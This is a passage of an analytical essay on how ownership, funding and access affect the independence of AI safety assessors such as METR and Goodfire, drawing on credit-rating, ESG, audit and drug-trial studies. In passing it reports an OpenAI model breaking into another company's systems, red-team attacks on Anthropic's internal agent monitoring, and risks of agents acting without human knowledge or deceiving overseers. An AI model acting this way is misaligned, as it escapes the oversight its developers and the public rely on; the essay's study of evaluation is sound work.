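None of the shareholding limits in the table would exclude this second assessor, even though its largest customer could put it out of business. The SEC's general test might, because it covers any relationship between the two companies that creates "a mutual or conflicting interest". But someone would have to judge that case by case, and an assessor that wanted to keep the customer would have a strong incentive to judge leniently.

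A developer that provides sixty percent of an assessor's revenue doesn't always have the same power over it. If the developer has signed a three-year contract that it can't cancel, its leverage is low at first and grows as renewal approaches. An assessor with a waiting list of other customers can also be blunt with less risk. Revenue figures are therefore most useful alongside the length of the contract and the assessor's cash reserves.

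### METR's money and METR's access

METR is an example of an assessor that has not accepted funding from AI companies, although it uses "significant free tokens" from them. It also refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. METR says it is funded mostly by donations, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office.

METR's policy on gifts from employees used to be looser. In an earlier fundraising post under the username elizabethbarnes, METR was open to gifts from individual staff at AI developers, as long as the donors weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR can better afford the stricter policy now that it has raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, as its *Updates* reported in August 2026.

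The ban covers employees but not outside shareholders. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, METR's supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn backs. Money connected to Tallinn, one of Anthropic's richest investors, can therefore reach METR through the fund, even though a junior engineer at Anthropic can't give METR $100. METR has many other donors, which should make it less dependent on any one of them.

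*Who Funds the Watchdogs* argues that financial independence shifted METR's problem to access instead of solving it. But a paid assessor needs access just as much, so financial independence did not create that problem. Both METR and Apollo depend on the companies they assess for access, but only Apollo also accepts payment from them.

METR has been unusually open about how relying on developers for access affects its work. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk that AI agents within AI companies could start operating without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a good deal of confidential information. Unlike some developers under earlier arrangements, they had no right to approve the public report.

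In return, METR let each company withdraw silently at any point before the company approved the use of its confidential information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then left. The companies could also remove confidential details, and METR flagged only the removals it considered highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships affected the design of the exercise and some smaller decisions, including which removals to contest.

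METR stands by its conclusions, but it also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Dropping claims it can't defend is good practice, and would suggest bias only if METR accepted flattering claims on weaker evidence. Readers probably lost more from METR's decision to avoid prominent comparisons between companies, since a customer or regulator may well want to know which developer has the weakest controls.

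Some evidence suggests that METR can criticise a developer without losing access. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and found its conclusion inadequately supported. Among other problems, METR thought a survey about how people used the model was too small and poorly framed to reveal much about overall risk. That September it tested Claude Opus 5.5 before release, and in October and November it published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's next risk report. However, a finding that a report is badly argued does a developer much less harm than a finding that it should delay a model.

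Limited access can also weaken an assessment, even when the assessor is unbiased and under no pressure. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes two cases of outside researchers working inside a developer. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into another company's systems. The researchers could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data.

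The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host more assessments of this kind. Closer access would let assessors find more, but they would also lose more if a developer withdrew it. Charnock and colleagues recommend agreeing the terms of access and independence in advance, which would make it harder for a developer to narrow them after an awkward finding.

### A company that publishes no verdicts

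An interpretability company that helps a developer's engineers understand a model, and publishes no judgements about it, isn't an assessor. If the developer owns 20 percent of the company, the public has little reason to object, because no outsider relies on the company's findings about the model. The company's other customers might still worry about their secrets.

An interpretability company, like a red-teaming company, needs more independence if the developer publicly cites its private advice as evidence that a model is safe. If the company itself began to certify models, its earlier advice could become a bigger problem than the developer's shares in it. The SEC asks whether a relationship leaves an accountant "auditing his or her own work", and an interpretability company would be doing the same if it certified a model it had helped to fix. European law similarly bars rating analysts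 from making recommendations about the design of certain complex securities that their agency expects to rate. Goodfire could keep Anthropic as a shareholder and remain a useful supplier of tools, but its public verdicts on Anthropic's models would be harder to trust.

### Why shares still matter

A rule that covered only shares would exclude an assessor with a 0.5 percent shareholder but allow one that relied on a developer for most of its income. It also wouldn't address METR's dependence on access. But shares should still have their own rule, partly because an assessor normally can't force a shareholder to sell, whereas it can decline to renew a contract, return unused credits or find another donor. A developer that buys shares in a small tool supplier may still own them five years later, when the supplier has become an assessor whose findings governments rely on.

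Shareholders can get rights that customers rarely have, such as access to the assessor's accounts and customer list, or a veto over new fundraising.

A complete ban on shares forbids some harmless stakes, but it is easier to enforce than a limit on influence. An assessor can check its shareholder register in an afternoon, although it may need longer to find out who backs a fund. To judge whether a customer has too much influence, somebody must examine the assessor's contracts, cash reserves and chances of finding other work, and reasonable people will disagree about the result.

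Shares and revenue can also reinforce each other. Suppose a developer supplies 60 percent of an assessor's revenue and holds 10 percent of its shares, with a right to match any offer for the company. If the developer stops buying from the assessor after a quarrel and the assessor replaces the lost revenue, the developer loses its power as a customer but still owns the shares. If a rival developer or an independent testing group later tries to buy the assessor, the original developer can match the offer and take control.

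## Whether ownership changes what an assessor finds

If a developer owns shares in its assessor, outsiders have a reason to doubt the assessor's findings, which may still be right. To conclude that ownership distorts what the public learns about AI systems, one has to accept four premises:

1. The investor can influence the assessor.
2. The assessor gains by pleasing the investor.
3. That gain changes the assessor's findings or its choice of questions.
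4. Outsiders can't detect the change and correct for it.

The argument fails if any of its three premises is false. The details of a particular deal can largely settle the first two. Testing the third requires data, most of which comes from credit ratings, pollution audits and drug trials.

### Small stakes, reputation and other customers

An investor can have influence without a board seat. In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, a law-journal article about AI companies that give outsiders control to protect the public, Weiss argues that investors and technology partners have influence beyond formal control because they supply money, computing power and knowledge. Even directors who care only about the public interest may give way to them if the startup would otherwise fail. Weiss is writing about AI developers, but a safety vendor that needs a developer's models and another round of funding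 faces similar pressure.

Many stakes look too small to change what an assessor finds. Anthropic probably owns about half a percent of Goodfire and has no known board seat there. It could still hurt Goodfire by giving a lukewarm reference to investors in the next funding round, which might cost the company far more than Anthropic's shares are worth. But those investors would very probably ask Anthropic's opinion even if it owned no shares, because few other companies know as much about interpretability. With a stake this small, most of the developer's influence comes from its position in the industry.

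Pleasing an investor can also lose an assessor money. Suppose an assessor earns $10 million a year, including $1 million from a developer that owns part of it and would leave after a harsh report. A lenient report keeps that $1 million, but if outsiders discover the leniency, the assessor loses half its other business, or $4.5 million. Leniency is then profitable only if the chance of discovery is below about 22 percent.

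Credit rating agencies have long defended themselves with this argument about reputation. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, cite two reasons to doubt it. Becker and Milbourn found that stronger competition from Fitch, the third-largest agency, coincided with lower-quality ratings from the two largest, Moody's and S&P. Frank Partnoy argued that companies buy ratings largely because regulations favor rated bonds, so an agency can prosper even if its ratings give investors little information.

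AI assessors may soon have a guaranteed market. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) report in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that an Illinois law will require large frontier developers to undergo yearly outside audits from 2028. This requirement will keep some auditors in business, but not necessarily those with the best reputations.

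Having other customers does not always make an assessor stricter. If those customers are also developers, most of them would like favorable findings about their own models too. An assessor with ten such customers does not depend on any one of them, but is still under pressure to be lenient. Insurers and governments are better protection as customers because they lose if they rely on an overly favorable finding.

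### Moody's and its large shareholders

The closest evidence on ownership comes from Moody's, which became a separate listed company in October 2000. Over the next ten years, Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway held an average of 16.4 percent of its shares and the asset manager Davis Selected Advisors held 6.9 percent. Both also owned shares in companies whose bonds Moody's rated. Kedia and colleagues studied whether Moody's gave those companies more favorable ratings.

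The study covered 9,550 corporate bonds issued between 2001 and 2010 and rated by both Moody's and S&P. For each bond, it measured how much higher or lower Moody's rating was than S&P's. A healthy company should get good ratings from both agencies, so comparing the two removes much of the effect of differences between companies. A bond counted as linked to a shareholder if the shareholder had held at least 5 percent of Moody's for three years and the issuer had made up at least 0.25 percent of the shareholder's portfolio for a year. This definition gave 927 linked bonds. The comparison also controlled for the issuer's size, debt, profits and industry, the terms of the bond, and the quarter of issue.

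Relative to S&P, Moody's rated the linked bonds 0.467 notches higher than other bonds. A notch is one step on the rating scale, such as from A- to A, so the difference was equivalent to an extra step for almost half of the linked bonds. Kedia and colleagues estimate that this saved the issuer of an average $325 million bond about $400,000 a year in interest. When both agencies made the same downgrade within a year, Moody's also lagged S&P by about 71 days more for linked companies than for others.

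Some details suggest that the shareholders caused the effect. It was larger for Berkshire's companies (0.59 notches) than for those of Davis (0.45), which owned less of Moody's. It reached 0.73 notches for the tenth of linked companies in which the two investors held the largest stakes. Companies held by shorter-term large shareholders of Moody's got no significant advantage. Moody's hadn't favoured Berkshire's and Davis's companies before it was listed.

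Moody's may instead have known more about these companies through the shared owner, and its higher ratings may have been correct. Kedia and colleagues found no sign that the higher ratings went with a lower estimated risk of default, or that markets reacted more strongly when Moody's changed a linked company's rating. But the market test was weak because it included only about 34 of Moody's rating changes for linked companies, a figure calculated from the paper's proportions. The researchers also couldn't check the ratings against actual defaults, because no new bond from a linked company defaulted within two years of issue.

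Earlier work by the same researchers suggests a rival explanation that is harder to dismiss. *Did going public impair Moody's credit ratings?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2013) also used S&P as the benchmark, but compared bonds from before and after Moody's listing. Moody's rated 5,722 new bonds from 1995 to 1999 an average of 0.30 notches lower than S&P did, and 2,783 bonds from 2001 to 2005 an average of 0.29 notches higher. S&P remained a division of the publisher McGraw-Hill throughout, and there was no evidence that its own standards had changed. The shift at Moody's was larger for financial companies and for large, frequent bond issuers, which were valuable customers. The 2014 journal version reports the same pattern for structured finance products, the complex securities at the centre of the 2008 crisis.

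Moody's therefore seems to have become keener to please its customers at about the time it acquired its large shareholders. Some companies mattered to it both as customers and as its shareholders' investments, such as the bank Wells Fargo, in which Berkshire held shares. The later study adjusts for size and industry, which should remove much of this overlap, though perhaps not all of it. The earlier study also rests on a single event, as Kedia and colleagues acknowledge, so something else that changed at Moody's around 2000 could explain part of the shift.

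Moody's told the Financial Times that coincidental ownership of its shares had "absolutely no bearing on our ratings actions". Rajgopal accepted that the study doesn't prove that analysts deliberately changed ratings, "but there's a lot of statistical smoke", he told Emory Business. Ownership could have influenced ratings without anyone giving an order, because Berkshire's and Davis's large holdings were public and a company could easily mention its famous shareholder when it met Moody's about a new bond.

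Later work supports this finding. The published paper, *Large shareholders and credit ratings* (2017), confirms the main result when Moody's ratings are compared with Fitch's as well as S&P's, but reports only weak evidence that S&P favoured the owners of its parent company. *Unveiling Rating Bias through Synthetic Controls* estimates what ratings Berkshire's companies would have received if Moody's had not gone public. It finds that their actual ratings were significantly higher and the gap persisted.

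For AI, the closest parallel is a venture fund that owns shares in both a developer and its assessor. The study is weaker evidence about a developer that buys into its assessor, because the companies that Moody's rated didn't own Moody's. Berkshire's percentage stake in Moody's was also more than 30 times Anthropic's probable stake in Goodfire. The study found no effect for shorter-term shareholders, which suggests that small or temporary holdings matter less. However, a ten-person testing firm might be more sensitive to its investors than a listed company with hundreds of institutional shareholders.

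### Two studies of ESG ratings

ESG ratings, which grade companies on environmental, social and governance matters, provide a second test. Tang, Yan and Yao (2025), in *The Determinants of ESG Ratings*, found that companies that shared a large shareholder with the rating agency KLD tended to get higher ratings from it. When a change in KLD's own shareholders created such a link, KLD upgraded the companies concerned, while other agencies did not change their ratings. This is stronger evidence than a simple comparison, because the new link did not result from anything the rated companies did.

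Companies that shared an owner with the ESG rating agency KLD and had a high initial rating went on to have worse ESG records, which suggests that KLD had been too generous. Part of the effect seems to have come from information passed through the shared owner, for instance about minor items that KLD's method rewards. Tang and colleagues caution that they studied one agency over a fairly short period and can't be certain which mechanism caused the effect.

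*Do Commercial Ties Influence ESG Ratings?* (2024) found that after Moody's and S&P acquired ESG rating agencies, those agencies gave higher ratings to companies that already paid the new owner for credit ratings. The effect was greater for companies that did more business with the owner, and the inflated ratings were worse at predicting later ESG news. To protect its own business, a developer might similarly want its assessor to be lenient with an important partner. But Moody's and S&P had taken the agencies over, so the study is stronger evidence about acquisitions than about minority stakes.

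### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experiment on assessors' incentives changed who chose and paid the assessors, but not who owned them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must submit a yearly environmental audit, and each normally hires and pays its own auditor. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator for two years to test an alternative. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, randomly assigned half the plants in each region to the new system, and left the rest under the old one.

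The new system differed in four ways. Each plant had to use an auditor the researchers assigned at random. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover proper measurements. An independent technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat some of the readings, with a 20 percent chance of a check. In the second year, the auditor's pay also depended on how closely the original readings matched the repeated ones.

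Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit, and many of the invented figures fell just below it. Plants often paid less for an audit than honest measurements would have cost, so some auditors presumably did not take all the readings. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Plants then cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest cut it most.

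Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so better auditors can't explain the improvement. The old system's rules already barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a dishonest auditor could lose its certification. Those rules had not outweighed the auditors' wish to keep their clients.

In the case of payment, the experiment strongly supports the third premise, that a financial gain can change what an assessor reports. It did not test how share ownership affects an assessor, because the ownership of the audit firms stayed the same. It also can't separate the effects of the four changes, which limits its use as a guide to rules for AI, though Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped on its own.

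### Sponsored answers and sponsored questions

Medicine has enough studies to separate sponsorship's effect on conclusions from its effect on which questions researchers study. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) covered 75 papers that compared drug and device studies with different sponsors. Manufacturer-sponsored studies were 27 percent more likely to report that the product worked and 34 percent more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 60 percent of other studies reached a favourable overall conclusion, about 80 percent of the sponsored ones would.

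Standard checks for flaws in a study's methods did not explain the difference. A sponsor can get a favourable result from a carefully run trial by comparing its drug with a weak alternative, or by measuring the outcome on which the drug does best. A more innocent explanation is that companies may mainly pay for large trials of drugs they already have good reason to think will work.

A sponsor can also influence what gets studied without affecting any single result. Fabbri, Lai and colleagues reviewed 36 studies in *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (2018) and found that companies tended to favour research on products and activities they could sell. Internal documents also showed companies directing research towards topics that supported their legal and political positions. If companies paid for a hundred sound trials of pills and none of exercise, every published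 result could be correct, but doctors would know far more about pills than about exercise.

Sponsorship is again a payment rather than a shareholding, but an investor has at least as much opportunity as a sponsor to shape the agenda, because it can decide which companies exist.

### What venture funding favours

Because venture funds need a large rise in a startup's value, they favour products with many buyers. Suppose one safety vendor sells a monitoring filter to 2,000 deployers for $50,000 a year each, and another charges eight developers $1 million a year each to test whether their frontier models could help someone make a biological weapon. Their annual revenues are $100 million and $8 million, so at ten times revenue the companies are worth $1 billion and $80 million. A fund that bought shares in each at a valuation of $200 million would make five times its money on the filter vendor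 and lose more than half of it on the testing company, even if the tests prevented far more harm.

Research on some severe risks may have no buyer. A developer gains little from proof that its model might deceive its overseers, unless a law or a customer demands the test. Most victims of a disaster would never have bought anything from the developer or the vendor.

The funding rounds of early 2026 partly fit this account. Nearly all the money for evaluation went to LMArena, which ranks chatbots by users' votes. Monitoring and governance software together raised about eighteen times as much as red-teaming. METR, which evaluates catastrophic risks, relies mostly on donations. The main exception is Goodfire, which works on interpretability, where much of the work is still basic research.

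These rounds don't show that venture funding reduced the amount of work on severe risks. LMArena's investors would probably have bought shares in another fast-growing company rather than given the money to METR. Venture funding could more plausibly reduce that work by drawing researchers away from nonprofits. Few researchers can evaluate frontier models well, and a startup with $150 million can offer them salaries and shares that a nonprofit can't match. A founder who starts with a product for deployers and plans to study severe risks later may also find that by then the staff and budget are committed to customers' requests.

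Founders can try to protect unprofitable work by giving control to people with no financial interest in the company. Weiss doubts that this would achieve much, because such people still need the investors' money and may know less than the founders about the technology. In a summary for the European Corporate Governance Institute, Weiss adds that unusual structures can make it harder to raise capital and hire staff, especially for a startup without the fame of OpenAI or Anthropic.

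There is also a good case for venture funding. Between January 2024 and May 2026, it brought specialist AI safety companies roughly twenty times the commitments that METR announced in August 2026. A vendor with thousands of paying deployers doesn't depend on one developer or one donor. Its customers expose the product to real attacks and complain if it fails, which creates pressure to fix faults that grants rarely provide. Some commercial tools could also help with severe risks later. For example, interpretability tools might reveal dangerous behaviour that ordinary tests miss.

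The harms that deployers pay to prevent matter in their own right. Kalkar and colleagues think that plans for independent evaluation focus too much on catastrophic risks from frontier models and too little on how AI performs in a particular school or hiring process. On their view, venture money goes to a neglected problem. Laws can also create buyers for work on severe risks. The Illinois audits, which must cover catastrophic risk, will be an early test of this. Venture funding is therefore most worrying if it is the only funding for safety work, and less so if donors and governments pay for what deployers won't.

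### Whether outsiders can correct for bias

A bias does less harm if readers know about it. An investor who knew that Moody's rated Berkshire's companies half a notch too high could subtract half a notch. Bond buyers don't seem to have done so. Kedia and colleagues found that a higher Moody's rating reduced borrowing costs about as much for companies linked to Moody's shareholders as for other companies. This part of the study used only 1,618 bonds, though, so it could have missed a small adjustment by investors.

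Experts may be better at allowing for an assessor's conflict of interest. *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) examines loans whose interest rate rises if the borrower's credit rating falls. Rating agencies were slower and less likely to downgrade a borrower when doing so would raise its costs, especially if the borrower was one of the agency's most profitable clients. The banks that made the loans took this into account when pricing them, and were more likely to sell the loans with the greatest conflict. The buyers adjusted less for the conflict.

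A large bank that buys access to an AI model may have the staff to test it and to ask who owns the assessor. A small company or a member of the public is more likely to accept a favourable report without question. Experts' ability to detect bias could even make things worse for everyone else if they quietly avoid the risky product and leave it to buyers who know less.

Readers of AI evaluations often lack the information to make any correction. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, scored 20 reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025 on how fully they described the circumstances of the evaluation. The average score for describing who chose the assessors and how they were paid was 0.15 out of 2. Seventeen of the reports scored zero on this item, including all seven by METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. The scores cover only what was in the reports.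 METR and Apollo publish information about their funding elsewhere, but readers of the reports may not know to look for it.

### What direct evidence from AI would require

No known study compares the findings of AI assessors whose investors include developers or common owners with those of other assessors. The most informative recent case concerns access. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, doing the equivalent of about two and a half people's full-time work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

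METR then publicly disagreed with its host. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of its report, Anthropic was less certain. It gave a central estimate just below two and conceded that the true figure might be higher (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

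An assessor that depends on a company for access can still criticise it. METR needed Anthropic's permission to see the private report and still used it to criticise the public one. Its criticism of Anthropic's February report had also had some effect, as METR's updated review anticipated changes to the public text. But Anthropic kept considerable control over what readers could check. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted.

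The episode can't show how ownership affects an assessor's findings, because METR is a nonprofit with no shareholders. SaferAI's low scores for Anthropic showed that public criticism doesn't rule out consistent leniency either. To detect such leniency, researchers would need to compare two assessors on the same models, as Kedia and colleagues compared two rating agencies on the same bonds.

Suppose developer X owns part of assessor A, and assessor B has no tie to any developer. Both test X's model and a rival's, with the same access, budget and time. A reports six serious flaws in X's model and ten in the rival's, while B reports nine and ten. Since A found as many flaws as B in the rival's model, its shortfall of three on X's model probably isn't due to a general lack of skill. Bias could explain the shortfall, but so could chance, so researchers would need many such comparisons.

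Planting flaws would strengthen the test because researchers would know the right answer, much as repeated readings in Gujarat revealed the true pollution level. Assessors should also commit to their methods in advance, and judges who don't know which assessor wrote a report should rate how serious its findings are. To study the choice of questions, researchers could let each assessor design its own tests and see which risks it left out.

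The main obstacle to testing this is the small number of suitable companies. Among safety vendors whose funding rounds are on record, Anthropic's stake in Goodfire is the only confirmed direct investment by a developer, and Goodfire mainly sells tools rather than assessments. A study comparing assessors' findings before and after a developer invests would need fewer companies, but it would require comparable records from before the investment.

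## Investors that compete with a vendor's customers or own both sides

A developer may have good reason to worry if a rival owns part of its safety vendor, even if the vendor's reports are unbiased. The developer's confidential information may reach the rival. The rival may also gain control over a service that its competitors need, and could then raise the price, delay their work or refuse to serve them.

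A vendor that tests a model before release learns what the model can do, where its safeguards fail and roughly when the developer will launch it. An interpretability vendor may also see the model's weights and training records. Even small details can be valuable. A rival that learned only that a developer had booked three weeks of urgent testing in March could guess the launch date and bring forward its own.

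Fear of a leak can do harm even if no leak occurs. A developer that distrusts a vendor's investors may withhold its newest model or limit what the vendor's staff can see, and the vendor may then miss a danger it would otherwise have found.

A developer that invests in a vendor has more to gain from cutting off its rivals when it owns less of the vendor, because it bears less of the lost profit. Suppose a vendor makes $4 million a year in profit from serving a developer's rivals, and the developer would gain $2 million a year if losing the service delayed those rivals' models. A developer that owned the whole vendor would lose $4 million to gain $2 million, so it would let the vendor keep serving them. A developer that owned 20 percent would bear only $800,000 of the loss and keep the whole $2 million, so it would profit from cutting the rivals off but would normally lack the power to do so.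 Minority stakes are therefore most worrying when they carry more control than their size suggests, for instance through a veto over large contracts.

### When startups take a competitor's money

Founders have long worried that a corporate investor will copy their technology. *Swimming with Sharks* (Katila, Rosenberger and Eisenhardt, 2008) examines when founders take that risk, using data on 701 technology startups in five industries between 1979 and 2003. The "sharks" are corporations that can offer a startup things a venture fund can't, but have more reason to misuse what they learn. About one funding round in five included a corporate investor, and 55 percent of the startups took corporate money at least once.

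Startups were more likely to turn to corporate investors when they needed a lot of money or help with manufacturing. A one-standard-deviation increase in the need for money raised the probability of having a corporate investor by 10 percent, and the same increase in the need for manufacturing resources raised it by 4 percent. The need for marketing help had no clear effect.

Startups were also more willing to accept corporate money when they could protect themselves. They could do this by waiting for a later round, when they had turned their ideas into products and settled their plans, or by relying on secrecy in industries where trade secrets work well. Patents made no significant difference, perhaps because competitors can learn from a patent how an invention works.

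In *Limitations to interorganizational knowledge acquisition*, Dushnitsky and Shaver (2009) studied 1,646 young companies funded in the 1990s. Investments by corporations in the startup's own industry were less likely where the law protected inventions weakly and more likely where it protected them strongly. They suggest that a corporation won't invest until the founder explains the invention, and that a founder with weak legal protection won't explain it to a company that could copy it.

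The two studies seem to disagree about legal protection partly because they address different questions. Katila and colleagues asked whether strong patents attracted more corporate investors of every kind, while Dushnitsky and Shaver asked whether legal protection made close competitors more acceptable as investors. Legal protection could matter a great deal for a startup considering a competitor's money and very little for one whose investor works in another industry.

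Most safety vendors probably have weak legal protection. A new way to draw out a model's hidden abilities is hard to patent, and a developer can copy it after seeing it once. Both studies would therefore predict that vendors avoid developers' money, at least in early rounds. Goodfire was less than a year old when it accepted $1 million from Anthropic, but it presumably valued Anthropic's knowledge or name more than the money.

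These studies concern the startup's own secrets. A safety vendor also holds its customers' secrets, and it has somewhat less reason to guard those, because the customer suffers most of the loss if they leak. The vendor's main incentive to protect them is the fear of losing customers.

Some corporate investors try to reduce these worries. One told Katila and colleagues that it didn't ask for exclusivity or for unusual rights to get information or buy the startup, and that it was happy for another corporation to join the round. Others said they often preferred not to have a board seat. A director has to act in the startup's interests, and a former head of the venture arm at Sun, a computer maker, said that "the interests of a corporation and a venture are seldom, if ever, aligned".

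The lack of a board seat is therefore less reassuring than it looks. An investor without one is kept out of confidential meetings, but is also free to put its own business first.

### Scale AI after Meta's investment

Customers can react quickly when a competitor buys into their supplier, as Scale AI's did. The company, founded in 2016, sold labelled training data to most of the large AI developers. In June 2025 Meta, which trains its own models, paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, which implies a value of about $29.2 billion for the whole company.

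Meta's shares in Scale AI carry no votes, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025), so on paper Meta could not choose Scale's directors or block its decisions. But Nguyen (2025) reported in *How Meta’s $14.3B Scale AI investment triggers shake-up* that Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to run Meta's new "superintelligence" unit and kept a seat on Scale's board. By December 2026 Wang was Scale's chairman and Meta's chief AI officer, according to Sina Finance's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026).

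Non-voting shares did little to address the worry that customers' information would reach a competitor. Orders for training data can reveal a developer's plans. For example, a company that orders thousands of worked examples in tax law is probably trying to improve its model's tax advice. A chairman normally sees reports on major customers, and Scale's chairman worked for a competitor of those customers.

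Google, Scale's largest customer, reacted first. It had planned to pay Scale about $200 million in 2025 for training data, including data for its Gemini models, but five people told Reuters that it now planned to cut ties (*Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say*, 2025). Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI were also reportedly looking to distance themselves from Scale.

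OpenAI at first said it would keep working with Scale AI. On 16 June, Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI plans to continue working with Scale AI* that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had stressed the value of having many suppliers. Three days later, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was phasing out its work with Scale. OpenAI said it had begun to do so before the Meta deal, so ownership may explain only part of its decision.

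Scale told customers more than once that it remained independent and would protect their data, according to the newsletter Data Phoenix. Google still left, even though there was no public evidence that Scale had given Meta anyone's secrets. Customers had no easy way to check Scale's promises, and they could hire other companies to label their data.

The break may not have been complete. In December 2026 Scale cut dozens of jobs from its frontier data team, which Faisal (2026), in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*, described as serving labs including OpenAI and Google. Either those companies kept or resumed some work with Scale, or the description was out of date. Scale's business had certainly shifted. Dina (2026), in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*, saw the appointment that summer as a turn towards ordinary businesses.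 Sina Finance lists Scale's customers as the accounting firm EY, the Mayo Clinic, the US defence department and Meta itself.

The founders and early investors who approve such a deal can gain from it even if several other developers stop using the vendor. Meta, for example, paid about 70 times what Google had planned to spend with Scale that year. The customers that leave bear the cost of finding a new supplier.

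Scale is an imperfect analogy for safety vendors because, although it also evaluates models, its main product was training data, which developers could buy elsewhere. A safety vendor with rare interpretability skills might be harder to replace, so a developer might stay despite its doubts. The information at risk could also be more sensitive, because a safety vendor looks for a model's weaknesses. On the other hand, Meta bought almost half of Scale and hired its chief executive, which gave customers much more to fear than a developer that owns half a percent of a vendor and has no board seat.

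### Goodfire's dealings with OpenAI

An AI developer owns shares in Goodfire, and that developer's closest rival is one of Goodfire's partners. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches inside and outside OpenAI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times, according to The Information.

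According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, the talks covered "a possible acquisition or partnership", and Altman was particularly interested in the work of Goodfire's Nick Cammarata, who used to work at OpenAI. The price under discussion was at least four times Goodfire's February valuation.

No purchase followed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, summarising the reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), wrote that Goodfire had turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable in another way. That could mean more useful to the world as an independent company, or worth more to its shareholders later. Refusing $5 billion is therefore some evidence, though not conclusive, that the founders care about independence.

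A sale of Goodfire to Anthropic's main competitor would have paid Anthropic about $22 million, if Anthropic still held the stake it probably bought in 2025. The sale would also have given that competitor ownership of an interpretability supplier. Anthropic could have managed without Goodfire more easily than most developers because it has its own interpretability team. It had at most half a percent of the votes, so it could not have stopped the sale unless its contract gave it some special right.

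The two companies became partners instead. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that would work inside OpenAI, along with METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for studying AI systems. Goodfire's researchers will use its software to examine the inner workings of OpenAI's models so they can monitor training, find faults and improve alignment.

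The work is called an "assessment", but OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work. If so, Goodfire's ownership matters little to the public unless OpenAI cites the work as proof that a model is safe. Goodfire would then be vouching for a company that had recently offered, or at least considered, a price for Goodfire that would have made its founders very rich, and might do so again.

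OpenAI has more reason than the public to care about who owns Goodfire. Anthropic very probably still holds its Goodfire shares, since there is no public sign of a sale and shares in a private company are hard to sell. The Information also called Goodfire "Anthropic-backed" when it reported the talks, though journalists may keep using that label after an investor has left.

Several things limit what Anthropic could learn. It has no known board seat or information rights at Goodfire. The headings in OpenAI's announcement include a secure on-site environment, disclosure of conflicts, and cool-off periods. Working on site makes it harder to copy files. A cool-off period usually restricts work for competitors after an assignment ends, which matters because researchers can't forget what they have seen.

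A leak through Goodfire's board would more likely involve Menlo Ventures than Anthropic. A Menlo partner sits on the board, and Menlo also owns shares in Anthropic and runs the Anthology Fund with it. Goodfire's directors would normally discuss a contract this important. They would not need to see technical findings about OpenAI's models, but they might learn the contract's price, length and purpose. The partner could leave the room for such discussions, but neither Goodfire nor Menlo has published a rule requiring this.

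Some knowledge will spread even if everyone behaves properly. If Goodfire's researchers discover at OpenAI that one method of finding faults works far better than another, they will presumably improve Goodfire's software, and other customers will benefit. This would happen even if Anthropic owned no shares in Goodfire, and it is mostly good for safety research. A contract therefore has to distinguish general lessons about methods, which Goodfire may reuse, from facts about OpenAI's models, which it may not.

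### LMArena and its common owners

LMArena ranks AI models by popularity. A user types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. LMArena turns millions of these votes into scores. The ranking provides little information about dangerous abilities, but developers often quote it when they launch a model, so a few points can matter a lot to them.

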